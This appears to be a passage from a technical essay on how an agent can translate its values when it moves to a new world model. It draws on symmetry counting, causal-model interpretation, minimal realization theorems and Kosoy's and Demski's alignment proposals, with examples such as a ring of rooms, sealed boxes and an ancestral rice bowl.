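In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out that such an agent might think it controls both robots or only its own, depending on where it draws the boundary around itself. They also argue that an agent with copies has no well-defined input and output channels. The signals still have names, but a command no longer corresponds to a single event in the world.

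Infra-Bayesian physicalism doesn't distinguish between the two robots either. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, Kosoy and Appel count only the copy that does best. They call the details of this definition somewhat arbitrary, but their theory requires that extra copies never make things worse for such an agent and that its death be the worst possible outcome. They find this requirement odd, because people can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives new definitions that remove it.

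### Places the agent cannot reach

A marked position helps the agent translate only the states it can reach from there. The building with two separate rings of 12 rooms has 288 symmetries when the agent's moves have labels. Marking the agent's current room rules out swapping the rings or rotating the agent's own ring, but the other ring can still rotate in 12 ways. If the agent values one particular room in the other ring, it now knows which ring that room is in, but not where in the ring.

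At first this does no harm, because none of the agent's plans lead there. But suppose it later discovers a door between the rings. Its new model then shows how to reach all 12 rooms in the other ring, but its old model has no corresponding door. To find the room it values, it would need something in that ring that both models record, such as another red door.

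## Do the agent's own actions need interpreting too?

The agent in the ring could rule out reflections because its two moves kept their names when it changed models. But a new model has to represent the agent's actions as events in the world, just as it represents rooms. An action can constrain a translation only if something determines which event in the new model counts as that action. Otherwise, the agent has to translate its moves as well as its rooms.

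### Renaming the moves along with the rooms

A joint relabelling renames the states and the actions together. It consists of a map σ on states and a map τ on the names of actions such that

σ(s·a) = σ(s)·τ(a)

for every state s and every action a. The earlier condition for respecting actions is the special case in which τ changes nothing.

Reflections of the ring failed the earlier condition, but they satisfy this one if τ swaps the two moves. If a reflection sends room i to room k − i, then moving clockwise from room i and then reflecting leads to room k − i − 1, and so does reflecting and then moving anticlockwise. The table shows how this changes the counts.

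| What stays fixed besides adjacency | Symmetries if the moves keep their names | Symmetries if the moves may swap names |
|---|---|---|
| The two moves | 12 | 24 |
| The two moves and the red door | 1 | 2 |
| The two moves and the current room | 1 | 2 |
| The two moves, the red door and a current room three steps from it | 1 | 1 |

When the red door is in room 3 and the names of the agent's moves can be swapped, the agent again can't tell room 0, which it valued, from room 6. If it was in room 6 when it changed models, its position rules out the remaining reflection, which would send room 6 to room 0. Its position also settles which move is which. In the old model, three anticlockwise moves lead from room 6 to the red door, so "anticlockwise" in the new model must be the move that does the same. If the agent had been in room 3 or room 9, its position wouldn't have helped, because the reflection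 leaves both rooms in place.

Letting the action names vary adds only limited ambiguity. In a deterministic system, once the renaming of the actions is fixed, where a joint relabelling sends one state still determines where it sends every state the agent can reach from there. If the agent can get from every state to every other, a system with n states and m actions therefore has at most n × m! joint relabellings. With 1,000 states and four actions, that is at most 24,000. The m! factor grows quickly, though, and ten actions can be renamed in over 3.6 million ways.

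Sensor readings can change names too. This makes no difference in the ring, where one reading occurs in one room and the other in eleven, so the agent can tell which is "red" by counting rooms.

Flipping de Blanc's corridor end to end exchanges the matrices for "left" and "right", and also the rows of the output matrix for the readings "left end" and "right end". If the agent also swaps both pairs of names, every number in the model stays the same. The mirror image of de Blanc's translation therefore fits as well as the original, but an agent that used it would go to the left end when it wanted to stand at the right end.

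Fixing one name is enough to prevent this. If "left" is fixed, so is "right", and the flip is no longer consistent with the moves. If the reading "left end" is fixed, the flip sends the left end to a place with the wrong reading. So the agent could lose track of what its motors do and recover it from its sensors, or use its motors to recover what its sensor readings mean.

The greenhouse has a similar ambiguity. If z′ = Az + Ba + noise, then replacing z with −z and a with −a gives an equation of the same form, provided the noise is symmetric. An agent that didn't know which direction of its control meant more heat could therefore swap hot and cold throughout its model. A real heater might resolve the ambiguity, because it can't run at negative power. If its normal setting is 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, it can go up by 8 but down only by 2, and swapping hot and cold would reverse those limits.

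### "Just more theory"

In his permutation argument, Putnam reinterprets every word of a language at once. An obvious reply is that "cat" refers to cats, not cherries, because cats stand in the right causal relation to people's use of the word. Putnam answered that this is just more theory, because a causal theory of reference consists of further sentences, and a permutation can reinterpret the words in those too, including "cause".

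In *On Determining Reference*, Devitt (1997) defends a counter-reply he first made in 1983, that causation itself ties words to things, whatever anyone's theory says about it. The sentence "causation fixes reference" does not tie them. Lewis agreed in *Putnam's Paradox* that an interpretation has to conform to any constraint on reference, not just make a description of that constraint come out true.

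Lewis also explained why the dispute tends to repeat itself. Whenever a defender describes a constraint, a critic can ask how the words of that description got their meanings. The defender can only repeat the same answer, which begs the question, or give a new one, which invites the same challenge. The defender may still be right, since "truth is one thing, winning disputations is another". Lewis traced the appeal of Putnam's position to the idea that people make their words refer by intending them to. On that view, any constraint would be one more thing that people say or think. Lewis rejected this view, and he preferred naturalness to causation as the constraint.

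In a program, the distinction between a constraint and a description of it is concrete. Suppose an agent's code compares what output 1 does in the old model with what it does in the new one. The reflections of the ring fail this comparison, whatever the agent believes about its outputs. Now suppose instead that the agent's model contains the statement "output 1 moves me clockwise", and its code accepts any translation under which all such statements are true. This agent can accept a reflection by reinterpreting "clockwise". Putnam's reply works against the second kind of agent but not the first.

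Devitt later came to think the appeal to causation was incomplete. Dogs also have causal connections to the word "cat", so someone could define another relation, reference*, that links "cat" to dogs by a different causal route. He therefore needed to say what is special about reference, and he answered that it explains what people do. For example, a woman thinks "I love that cat" and strokes Nana, the cat beside her. A thought about dogs would not explain the stroking. Likewise, if she believes "If I do x, I will get y", wants y and does x, then "y" refers to what she gets.

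This account suits an agent well, because an agent's transition matrices are made up of beliefs of the form "If I do x, I will get y". But the account uses what the woman did to work out what her words refer to, so it assumes we already know what she did. That is reasonable when she is stroking a cat. It is less clear what a robot has done when it has sent a number to a motor controller, turned its wheels and entered the next room, all in one chain of events.

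Devitt admits that causal theories have trouble picking out one causal link or one level of description. The word "cat" is causally connected to cats, but every cat is also a mammal and a feline, and he doubts that the word's causal history alone can explain why it means "cat" rather than "mammal" or "feline". Putnam added that what people single out as "the cause" depends on their interests. Devitt has no detailed answer, but he points out that accepting this objection would also cast doubt on causal explanations in psychology, economics and history.

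### Omar and Sofia

Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) show in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* how the choice of what counts as an action can make a model impossible to refute. They study causal Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects. Each variable has a rule for its distribution given its direct causes. An intervention, in their sense, is a change to one or more of these rules and exists only in the model. An action is something a person or machine does in the world. To get a prediction about an action, one needs an interpretation, which specifies the interventions, if any, that the action counts as.

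Their paper opens with a dialogue. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, which are correlated, and wants to know which causes the other. Sofia is sure that A causes B. She predicts that if he sets B to 5, A will keep its usual distribution, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Omar tries three times:

1. B varies with a mean of 0 and a variance of 7. Sofia points out that he hasn't set it to 5.
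2. B is always 5, but A is always 1. Sofia says that he must have intervened on A as well.
3. B is always 5 and A has its usual distribution. Sofia says that this proves her right.

The third attempt proves nothing, because she would have rejected any other result. Her prediction has become "if B is always 5 and A has its usual distribution, then B is always 5 and A has its usual distribution". Someone who thought B causes A would have expected A to average 2.5 when B is 5, and could have dismissed the third attempt in the same way, as a botched intervention that also affected A.

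Jørgensen and colleagues call Sofia's interpretation circular because, under it, an action counts as a particular intervention exactly when the results match what the model predicts for that intervention. They prove that under this interpretation every model that fits the data gathered without interventions is valid, so no experiment can show that such a model is wrong.

An agent could make Sofia's mistake with its own moves. Suppose it adopts the mirror image of the correct translation of the corridor. It sends the signal for "left" and ends up where its old model, under this translation, predicts that "right" would take it. If it concludes that it must have moved right, it can keep the translation, but it could defend any other translation the same way. This reasoning is circular because the agent decides what it did after seeing the result.

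### Why reasonable conditions lead back to the circle

One might hope to avoid the circle by laying down some sensible conditions on interpretations. Jørgensen and colleagues consider four:

- **D1:** If an action has the results that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- **D2:** An action doesn't count as two interventions with different predicted results.
- **D3:** Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions are on the list.
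- **D4:** An action that creates dependencies the diagram doesn't allow counts as no intervention at all.

They prove that any interpretation that meets all four is the circular one, at least for actions that change anything. Suppose an action counts as the intervention d. Its results fit the diagram by D4, so some intervention b, perhaps a complicated one that changes every rule, would produce exactly those results. Once b is added to the list, the action counts as b by D1 and still counts as d by D3. D2 then requires b and d to predict the same results. So d predicted exactly what happened, and the model could not have been wrong.

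At least one condition has to go, and the paper describes five interpretations that drop one or two of them.

| What counts as an intervention | Dropped | What can refute a model |
|---|---|---|
| Only a change that cuts each affected variable off from its causes | D1 | An action that cuts off some variables but only alters how others respond to their causes |
| Any action that changes the chosen variables in the right way, whatever else it changes | D2 | An action that affects several variables separately |
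| An exact match if the list has one, and otherwise the highest-ranked partial match | D3 | An action that matches a listed intervention only in part |
| An action that changes the right rules, even if it creates new dependencies | D4 | An action that creates new dependencies |
| Only the simplest action that makes the required change | D1, D2 | A simplest action with side effects that the model didn't predict |

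Omar's second attempt refutes Sofia's model under the interpretation that ignores side effects, because he set B to 5 and A did not keep its usual distribution. That may seem harsh, since he could have interfered with A by accident. Dropping D4 alone achieves little, because a model with an arrow between every pair of variables can still never be refuted. Jørgensen and colleagues don't expect the interpretation that drops D3 to be useful and include it mainly to show that D3 doesn't follow from the other conditions.

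Counting only the simplest action is closer to common sense. An experiment that paid people to smoke for a week would not measure the effect of smoking if they also took up exercise to compensate. But this approach needs a definition of "simplest". Suppose a person stands in front of six spots in a row, three on the left and three on the right. On the left, the nearest spot gives a penalty and the other two give a reward. A model predicts that going left brings a reward two times in three. The model is correct if the simplest way of going left is to pick a left-hand spot at random, but wrong if it is to take the shortest walk, because the person then always gets the penalty.

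Scientists usually rely on an unspoken agreement about how to carry out an experiment. Jørgensen and colleagues doubt that such an agreement will hold when a language model proposes experiments, a human carries them out and the model judges the results.

### A correctly identified model can still be invalid

Jørgensen and colleagues show that a learner can know which interventions produced its data, recover the latent variables and still have a model that fails for other actions.

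Their example has two latent variables, which we can take to be the temperature and humidity of a greenhouse. Both normally average 0, and raising the temperature by 1 raises the humidity by 0.5. There are three actions:

| Action | Average temperature | Average humidity |
|---|---|---|
| Electric heater | 1 | 0.5 |
| Humidity controller | 0 | 1 |
| Gas heater, which also gives off water vapour | 1 | 1 |

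The learner sees data from the undisturbed greenhouse, the electric heater and the humidity controller. Each device intervenes on just one variable, so a known theorem guarantees that the learner can recover temperature and humidity up to their order and scale. The gas heater gives the temperature the same distribution as the electric one, so the interpretation that ignores side effects counts them as the same intervention. The model then predicts an average humidity of 0.5 for the gas heater, but the actual average is 1. The interpretation that requires affected variables to be cut off from their causes gives the same result.

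Excluding such cases requires assumptions about every action the agent might take, not only those in its training data. If a builder replaced the electric heater with a gas one while the agent was changing models, the agent could match "heat" in the old model with "heat" in the new one and get a distorted translation, even if each model was accurate for the heater it was trained on.

An ontology shift can also show that what looked like one action was more than one. Jørgensen and colleagues use the example of total cholesterol, the sum of a harmful kind, LDL, and a protective kind, HDL. In their simplified numbers, raising LDL by 1 raises a heart disease score by 2, and raising HDL by 1 lowers the score by 1. A model that contains only total cholesterol predicts a rise of 0.5 in either case. "Raise cholesterol" has no single counterpart in a model that separates the two kinds, so an agent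 can't use that action to match the models until it knows which kind it had been raising.

### Actions that nobody recorded

An agent might learn about actions from videos of people, where it can see what happened but not what anyone chose to do. Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, asks when such an agent can recover the hidden actions. If a television in a video keeps changing channel, it may be faulty, or someone may be using a remote control. One viewer's video isn't enough to tell which. But if the channel changes more often for some viewers than for others, and viewers can affect the television only through the remote, the difference must come from their choices.

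Schur's model assumes that every demonstrator has the same k actions available, that these have the same effects for everyone, and that the learner knows k and who appears in each video. What follows an observation o for demonstrator e is then a mixture,

p(o′ | o, e) = Σₐ p(o′ | o, a) πₑ(a | o),

where πₑ(a | o) is how often that demonstrator chooses action a after seeing o. With a single demonstrator, many mixtures fit. If two outcomes are equally likely, there may be two actions that each guarantee one outcome, or two that each favour one outcome by three to one.

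Schur proves that the actions' effects and the demonstrators' policies are recoverable, up to the names of the actions, when the demonstrators differ enough. This condition is demanding because the method chooses, among the mixtures that fit, the one whose actions have the least spread-out effects. For every action and every observation, some demonstrator must never choose that action there. Suppose one person in the ring goes clockwise 80% of the time and another 30% of the time. The method would wrongly infer one action that leads clockwise 80% of the time and another that does so 30% of the time. To avoid this, it would need someone who always goes clockwise and someone who always goes anticlockwise.

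Without further conditions, the names could differ from one observation to the next. In the ring, there would be 2¹², or 4,096, ways to name the moves, and only two of them use the same name for "clockwise" in every room. Schur shows that the names must agree everywhere if the observations form a connected space, the effects of each action change continuously across it, and no two actions have the same effect. Twelve separate rooms don't form a connected space, but a smooth circular track would. The names could then be permuted only in the same way across the whole space, and a few labelled actions are enough to determine that permutation. Schur proposes a way to train networks on this principle but doesn't report any experiments.

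This last permutation is less dangerous than a joint relabelling, because the observations keep their meaning. An agent that mixed up the names would know where it wanted to go but set off in the wrong direction. Once it had a body of its own, every signal it sent would give it a labelled example of what that signal does, so it could correct the mistake after one step.

### The same wire before and after

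The natural defence of de Blanc's assumption is that an ontology shift changes the agent's model but not its wiring. Output 1 leads to the same motor before and after the shift, and the agent records when it sends a signal to output 1. The agent only needs code that pairs output 1 in the old model with output 1 in the new one, not a theory about which event in the world the signal was.

Jørgensen and colleagues accept a similar point about neural networks. Researchers often say which intervention an action performs in a high-level model by pointing to an intervention in a more detailed one, which raises the same question about the detailed model, and so on. This regress ends with artificial neural networks, because engineers built the network to compute exactly what its diagram shows, and it is clear what changing a neuron's activation means. Jørgensen and colleagues think these networks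 are an exception, but an agent's output channel seems to be one too, because it is also a part of the system that engineers have designed and can inspect.

I think the defence succeeds for an agent that changes nothing but its model, so joint relabellings shouldn't worry it.

It is weaker when something beyond the wire also changes, because the wire fixes which signal the agent sends but not what the signal does.

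### New motors and new sensors

De Blanc left open what an agent should do when someone replaces its sensors or motors. Suppose the agent in the ring gets a new motor while it is changing models. Output 1 used to move it one room clockwise and now moves it seven, and output 2 does the same anticlockwise. If the agent assumes that its outputs have the same effects as before, it will find exactly one translation that perfectly respects both outputs and the red door. In its old model, the valued room was three anticlockwise moves from the door. With the new motor, those moves take it from room 3 to rooms 8, 1 and 6, so it will value room 6 instead of room 0.

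The agent could not detect the mistake from its signals. It would have to notice that consecutive rooms it visits no longer share a doorway. It could then work out that the old action "clockwise" corresponds to a sequence of seven new moves, since 7 × 7 = 49 rooms, which is four full circuits plus one room. De Blanc also mentions models with time steps of different lengths, which would need the same kind of matching.

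Replacing parts one at a time is much safer than replacing them together. If the agent in the corridor gets new motors but keeps its sensors, it can try each motor signal and see which one takes it to where its sensors read "right end". If it later gets new sensors, it can use the motors it now understands to work out what the new readings mean. If it gets both at once, there are 2! × 3! = 12 ways to match its two moves and three readings with the old ones. Two of these fit, the correct one and its mirror image. The agent can still rule out the mirror image if it was at the right end during the repair and knows that nobody moved it.

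### When the models disagree about where the agent ends

Even with the same hardware, the boundary between the agent and the world can differ between two models, so a sensor reading in one may be an inferred variable in the other. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem assumes that two agents agree about what they observe, but Wentworth has also asked how to translate when they don't. If both models have the same inputs and outputs, the task is to match the latent variables between those inputs and outputs. If the inputs and outputs differ, the agent first has to find one model's boundary inside the other model, or find both boundaries inside a third model of the world.

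Suppose the old model of the ring treats "clockwise" as something the agent simply does. The new model places the boundary at the motor controller, so the agent's action is to send a current, and the wheels and battery are parts of the world. When the battery is flat, sending the current does nothing. The old action could then correspond to either of two things in the new model:

- **Sending the current.** This keeps the signal fixed, but no translation can respect it exactly. When the battery is flat, the agent sends the signal and stays where it is, and the old model has no room where "clockwise" does that.
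- **Moving to the next room.** The old model is now always right about what "clockwise" does, but only because a failed attempt no longer counts as "clockwise". This is Sofia's way of defending her model.

The agent can find the room it values without deciding whether its action is sending the current or moving to the next room. While the battery is charged, the two always happen together, so both give the same translation of the rooms. The agent can work out that translation using only the states where the battery is charged. It can then treat a room as the same room when the battery is flat, since the robot doesn't move when its battery runs out. The agent can't check that last step against the old model, which doesn't include batteries.

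## Which rival translations survive every anchor?

Suppose an agent's actions, observations and current state all keep their meaning when it changes models, and it has not misinterpreted any of its actions. In the ring of rooms, this leaves only one translation. A classical theorem gives the conditions under which the same is true of other systems.

Edward Moore proved the theorem for finite machines in the 1950s, and Kalman proved it for linear systems, remarking that the two results concern the same abstract facts. Take two deterministic models with known starting states that predict the same readings for every sequence of actions. If both are minimal, meaning that no model with fewer states makes the same predictions, exactly one isomorphism matches them. A minimal model meets two conditions:

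- **Reachable:** some sequence of actions leads from the starting state to each of the other states.
- **Observable:** for any two states, some sequence of actions leads to different readings.

Sontag (2026), in *Discrete-time polynomial systems with inputs and outputs*, gives a version even better suited to translation, because each model needs to meet only one of the conditions. If the new model is reachable and the old one is observable, exactly one map from new states to old ones respects the start, the actions and the readings. The new model can therefore be far more detailed than the old one.

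To translate a new state, the agent finds a sequence of actions that leads to it and follows the same sequence in the old model. This is the only translation that respects the actions. It could fail only if two sequences, v and w, led to the same new state but to different old ones. Since the old model is observable, some further actions would then give different readings after v than after w. In the new model they would give the same readings, because v and w lead to the same state there. The two models would therefore predict different results for the same experiment, which we assumed never happens.

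This is the best case for two reasons. Agents usually change models because the old one made wrong predictions, as in de Blanc's corridor, so the two models rarely make the same predictions for every experiment. The theorem also excludes states that the agent can't tell apart, even though the agent may care about the difference.

A minimal model can leave out something an agent values, as one of Kalman's examples shows. A circuit contains a coil and a capacitor, matched so that their effects on the current cancel. If the circuit starts at rest, applying a voltage charges the capacitor, but the current is the same as through a plain resistor. The minimal model is just the resistor, so an agent that wanted the capacitor charged would find nothing in it to value.

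### Models with hidden random states

Two minimal models can differ by more than a relabelling if their states are hidden and change at random. Suppose a sensor on a cat flap shows each hour whether a cat is in or out. Whenever the cat comes in, it goes out again an hour later. In the agent's old model, the cat goes to the garden or the barn with equal probability and stays there until it comes in. In the new model, it always goes to place X first and may move on to place Y.

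| Where the cat is | Comes in within the hour | Stays | Moves on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model: garden | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Old model: barn | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| New model: X | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| New model: Y | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |

In both models, the cat stays out for exactly one hour with probability 3/8, for exactly two hours with probability 7/32, and so on for every longer stay, so no sensor record could favour either model. Both have three states, the fewest that can produce these probabilities, but relabelling the states cannot turn one model into the other, because only the new model lets the cat move between outdoor places.

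In 1957, David Blackwell and Lambert Koopmans began studying whether the statistics of a process determine its hidden states. According to *Minimal Realization Problems for Hidden Markov Models* (2014), equivalent models are related by an invertible matrix if we allow "quasi" models, whose probabilities may be negative. Here the matrix matches Y with the barn, and X with an equal chance of the garden or the barn. If the agent valued the barn at 1 and the garden at 0, it should value Y at 1 and X at 1/2.

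If an agent started with the X and Y model and moved to the other, the garden would correspond to 2 parts X and −1 part Y. That is not a probability distribution, so none of de Blanc's translations would fit exactly. If this agent had valued Y at 1 and X at 0, the same arithmetic would give the barn a value of 1 and the garden a value of −1. These average to 0 when the cat has just gone out, as they should, but −1 is lower than any utility in the agent's old model. *On the Realization of Hidden Markov Models and Tensor Decomposition* (2020) identifies the ban on negative probabilities as the main difficulty in deciding whether a finite model exists.

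The smallest model is unique again if each state and the next reading must together determine the next state. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) describes this model, called the ε-machine. For the cat, it would need infinitely many states, one for each number of hours the cat has been out. These states are enough for the agent to predict the sensor, but they don't include where the cat is. *Information Symmetries in Irreversible Processes* (2011) explains that in other hidden Markov models, a predictor has to use a probability distribution over states instead of a single state.

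### Diamonds and perfect fakes

Behaviourally equivalent states, which the agent can't tell apart by any sequence of actions and observations, cause a simpler problem. Suppose a sealed box holds either a diamond or a perfect fake, each with probability 1/2, and no test can show which. The agent values the diamond at 1 and the fake at 0. A translation that swaps the two preserves every action and reading and changes no prediction, but it assigns 0 to the diamond and 1 to the fake. The agent can point to "whatever is in this box" in both models, but that doesn't help, because it doesn't know whether it is pointing to the diamond or the fake.

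With ten such boxes, the agent could swap the contents of each one independently, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 translations even if it never confuses one box with another. As in the ring, the number of rival utility functions these translations produce depends on the goal.

| What the agent values | Translations that leave its utilities unchanged | Rival utility functions |
|---|---|---|
| Having an even number of diamonds | 512 | 2 |
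| Having ten diamonds or ten fakes | 2 | 512 |
| Having as many diamonds as possible | 1 | 1,024 |

At first the ambiguity does no harm. Every plan has the same expected utility under all 1,024 translations, for the same reason as with the two identical rooms off the hall. An agent that wants as many diamonds as possible would refuse to sell a box for 0.4 whichever translation it used, because the box is worth 0.5 on average. But suppose the agent then adopts a model that includes a new kind of microscope, under which some boxes glow. Its old model doesn't indicate whether glowing boxes contain diamonds or fakes, so the agent could throw its diamonds away.

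If the old model had assigned the diamond a probability of 0.7, swapping the contents would have changed that number to 0.3. The agent could then rule out the swap, but only by using its prior beliefs as an anchor. It can't have learned the 0.7 by opening boxes, and the new model may assign a different probability.

Actions can also rule out the swap. Suppose a box from an honest dealer contains a diamond with probability 0.9, and one from a dishonest dealer with probability 0.1. The two purchases have different results in the old model, and a translation has to preserve the difference. But both boxes will give the same readings forever, so a minimal model would treat them as the same. An agent that switched to that model would no longer have a reason to pay the honest dealer more.

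### Rewards that an experiment can estimate

Vanessa Kosoy's essay *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* examines when an agent can learn to pursue something it doesn't directly perceive. In its first example, the agent knows what its actions do, and none of them is irreversible. Two states look the same, and two hypotheses disagree about which one is rewarded. The agent should always take the same action, but which action depends on which hypothesis is true, and no observation could favour either.

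One could replace the hidden reward with its expected value given what the agent has observed. Kosoy points out that this leaves every policy's expected utility unchanged but hides how much the agent is losing. If the hypotheses are equally likely and the reward is 1 in one state and 0 in the other, each action has an expected reward of 1/2, so the agent seems to be doing as well as possible, even though an agent that knew which hypothesis was true would get 1 every time.

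Kosoy's solution is to attach rewards to "instrumental states". An instrumental state specifies how likely each series of observations is under every policy the agent could follow. Behaviourally equivalent states therefore count as one instrumental state and must have the same reward. The reward must also be affine, so if a state behaves exactly like an equal mixture of two others, its reward must be halfway between theirs. This rule gave X a value of 1/2 in the cat example.

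Kosoy proves that for every affine, continuous reward function, there is an experiment that estimates the reward without bias. It estimates the reward of the state the agent was in when the experiment began, and it may destroy that state. For example, suppose an agent wants paperclips inside a box and pulls levers to shape scrap metal there. It can open a shutter to look inside, but opening it makes the machinery thrash about and ruin the paperclips. The agent has to learn from occasional looks and then leave the shutter closed, so it hardly ever sees what it values.

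Such a reward function applies to every model that has the same actions and observations, so the agent never has to translate it. But an agent with this reward function can't prefer a diamond to a perfect fake. Kosoy compares valuing such a difference to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose condition affects nothing. Donating to save a stranger's life abroad is different, because someone could check the result even if the donor never sees it.

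That comparison seems too harsh to me. Many people would rather own an original painting than a perfect copy because they care about the painting's history, not because they are confused about what they can test. Kosoy also describes "semi-instrumental" rewards, which can depend on the agent's past observations. With such a reward, an agent could value a box because it came from the honest dealer, but if the agent forgot where the box came from, it might never be able to estimate the reward again. These rewards are also so flexible that any behaviour would be optimal under at least one of them.

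If an agent starts with a reward function for one model, Kosoy's conditions only partly determine how to extend it. They fix the reward of any new state that behaves like a mixture of old ones. They allow many possible rewards for any other new state, and Kosoy suggests choosing the extension with the shortest program. It is unclear whether de Blanc's translations satisfy the affine condition, and Kosoy sees no reason why they should.

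### States the agent never reaches

Sontag's theorem determines the translation only for states that the agent can reach. A mistake about an unreachable state can't affect the agent's choices, at least until a new model reveals a way to get there.

Some states are reachable in principle but take too many steps to reach in practice. In one of Sontag's examples, the state is a number x, and choosing an input u changes it to x + u² − 2u. Since u² − 2u is never less than −1, the agent can raise x as much as it likes in one step but lower it by at most 1. It can reach every number, but starting from 0 it needs at least 1,000 steps to reach −1,000. An agent that will be switched off before then can't check its translation there.

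An agent may also care about things that it can't influence, such as the happiness of people it will never meet. If its utility is a sum of separate parts, mistranslating one of these things changes the utility of every plan by the same amount, so it doesn't affect any decision. If its utility isn't such a sum, the mistake can affect decisions. Suppose an agent wants at least one copy of a book to survive, and it has one copy while a distant library has another. If it wrongly concludes that the library's copy is safe, it may take less care of its own.

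The agent's own destruction causes a special problem for instrumental rewards. Kosoy gives the example of a robot bodyguard that can save someone only by blocking bullets with its own body. Whether the person lives or dies, the robot will observe nothing afterwards, so both outcomes are the same instrumental state and have the same reward. It would have no reason to prefer a sacrifice that works to one that doesn't. Giving these outcomes different rewards would solve this, but then there would be no guarantee that the agent could learn what it values. Kosoy also suggests having the agent rely on an outside advisor for irreversible decisions.

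### Ancestors and rice bowls

Values about things with no counterpart in the new model, such as ghosts, can sometimes still be translated. If someone wants ghosts to be happy but also has a view about how good a world without ghosts would be, a translation can map every state of the new model to a ghost-free state of the old one.

Demski describes a harder case, in which people justify almost everything they do by whether it makes their ancestors happy, and take for granted that their ancestors are still around. Suppose an agent like this believes, in its model, that its ancestors are happy whenever a bowl on the altar is full of rice and unhappy whenever it is empty. The agent then adopts a model that contains the bowl but no ancestors.

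Exactly one translation respects all the agent's actions and readings. It sends "full bowl" to "full bowl and happy ancestors", and "empty bowl" to "empty bowl and unhappy ancestors". The agent will therefore go on filling the bowl. That may be right if it valued honouring its ancestors, but if it wanted someone to be happy, filling the bowl wastes rice. So the only translation the anchors allow may still fail to preserve what the agent valued.

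### When one state becomes ten

New models often divide old states into finer ones. In 2013 the programmer Thomas Colthurst objected that de Blanc's method handles this badly. In his example, a robot lives on a line with ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and its utility is its position. It then discovers that the line has 100 positions, numbered 0 to 99. The obvious translation divides the new number by ten and rounds down, so positions 30 to 39 all become position 3. The translated utility is therefore flat within each group of ten and jumps by 1 at the start of the next. Colthurst thought the robot would want a smooth slope instead, such as x/10, where x is the new position.

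The staircase and the slope lead to different behavior if the robot can move one new position at a time and loses 0.05 with each step. With the staircase, it walks from 80 to 90, because it gains 1 and loses only 0.5 over those ten steps. It stops there because going further gains nothing. With the slope, each step gains 0.1, so it continues to 99.

A commenter replied that de Blanc's translations are stochastic, so the probabilities can shift gradually from one old position to the next. This is true when the models fit imperfectly. In de Blanc's corridor, old utilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 1, 2, 2.49, 3 and 4, because the new middle location is split between two old ones.

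The reply fails when a perfect translation exists. Suppose each of the robot's original moves takes it ten new positions, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. Moving right from any of the positions 90 to 99 does nothing, so a translation that respects the moves must send all of them to old position 9. Moving left from those positions then determines where the others go. The staircase is the only translation that respects the moves, even if stochastic translations are allowed. It does no harm until the robot gets a motor that can make smaller moves and has to value the positions in between.

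Colthurst proposed starting with a prior over utility functions and choosing the most plausible one whose average over each group of new states equals the utility of the old state. (For the line this gives x/10 − 0.45, and subtracting a constant changes no decisions.) He suggested three considerations for the prior:

- **Smoothness:** states that the agent can easily move between should have similar utilities.
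- **Symmetry:** if a relabelling respects the agent's actions, it should preferably leave the utilities unchanged.
- **Simplicity:** a short, fast program should be able to compute the utilities.

Symmetry is a sensible guide to new distinctions. If diamonds turned out to come in two mirror-image forms that nothing else in the model distinguished, the agent might as well value them equally. But symmetry can't resolve the old ambiguities, because swapping diamonds and fakes in the utility function gives another that is just as symmetric, smooth and simple. Requiring smoothness can also be a mistake, since a robot that must stay on its side of a border needs a utility function that jumps there.

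Colthurst accepted that there may be no correct answer in advance. If a designer makes a robot cautious about one resource and the robot later discovers another, nothing about the first resource determines how cautious it should be about the second. He concluded that designers have to supply both good values and good criteria for revising them.

*Underlying model of an imperfect morphism* (Stuart_Armstrong, 2021) proposes a way to measure how serious a shift is, which could help show when such criteria are needed. It measures how much the probabilities in two models would have to change for the models to fit together perfectly. The measure is small if the models make similar predictions or differ only in unlikely situations. But it ignores utilities, so in the sealed box example the correct translation and the swapped one both score zero.

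### Whether a map is the right aim

Demski and Wentworth disagree about how much a translation can achieve. They discuss an AI that acts on a person's behalf, so the old model is the person's and the new one is the AI's.

Demski doubts that we should look for a general method of matching models, because what to do when concepts change depends partly on the person's own preferences. He would have the AI use the person's prior as well as their utility function. If the evidence would lead the person to trust the AI's model, an AI that reasons from their prior will trust it too, so using that prior loses nothing. If the evidence wouldn't lead them to trust it, even a perfectly translated utility function may not help. For example, an AI that believed the moon was made of blue cheese could make plans that the person had good reason to reject.

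An earlier, similar proposal by Demski alarmed some readers because people's beliefs are full of mistakes. He now specifies that the AI should use the prior that people would endorse on reflection, including their preferred ways of revising concepts. People have often had to give up things they valued because those things turned out not to exist. In the case of the ancestors and the rice bowl, the AI would have to learn how people think such a loss should be handled.

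Wentworth thinks a general method of matching concepts probably exists. It would fail for some concepts, such as ghosts, but he thinks it could report an error instead of returning a wrong match. He agrees that the best solution would also need something like Demski's approach, since there is no obviously correct way to handle those errors.

A method could detect some failures, such as those with the plain ring and the sealed boxes, by finding that several translations fit equally well. The problem with the rice bowl would be harder to detect because only one translation fits, and it fits perfectly. I think Demski is right about cases like this, though his proposal depends on finding out what people would endorse, which may be at least as hard as matching the models.

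Kosoy asked how the AI in Demski's proposal could do better than the person if both have the same prior and the person already acts almost as well as that prior allows. Kosoy answered that the AI has different action and observation channels, which can include access to a computer. So the AI and the person would not share the anchors that an agent translating its own values can rely on.

### Natural latents

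Wentworth is optimistic partly because of his theorem with Lorell about latents, such as the temperature of a gas. The theorem doesn't involve actions. A latent is certain to translate if it accounts for all the dependence between two observables and can be determined from either one alone. Wentworth and Lorell call these "natural latents".

If one agent, Alice, can work out her latent from either of two observables, and another agent, Bob, has a latent that makes those observables independent, then Bob's latent determines Alice's. Once we fix the value of Bob's latent, the values Alice works out from the two observables are independent of each other, but they are also always equal. Independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so Alice's latent can take only one value for each value of Bob's.

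For the converse, Bob could use either observable as his latent, since each one accounts for all the dependence between the two. If Alice's latent has to be a function of whatever latent Bob chooses, she must be able to work it out from each observable alone.

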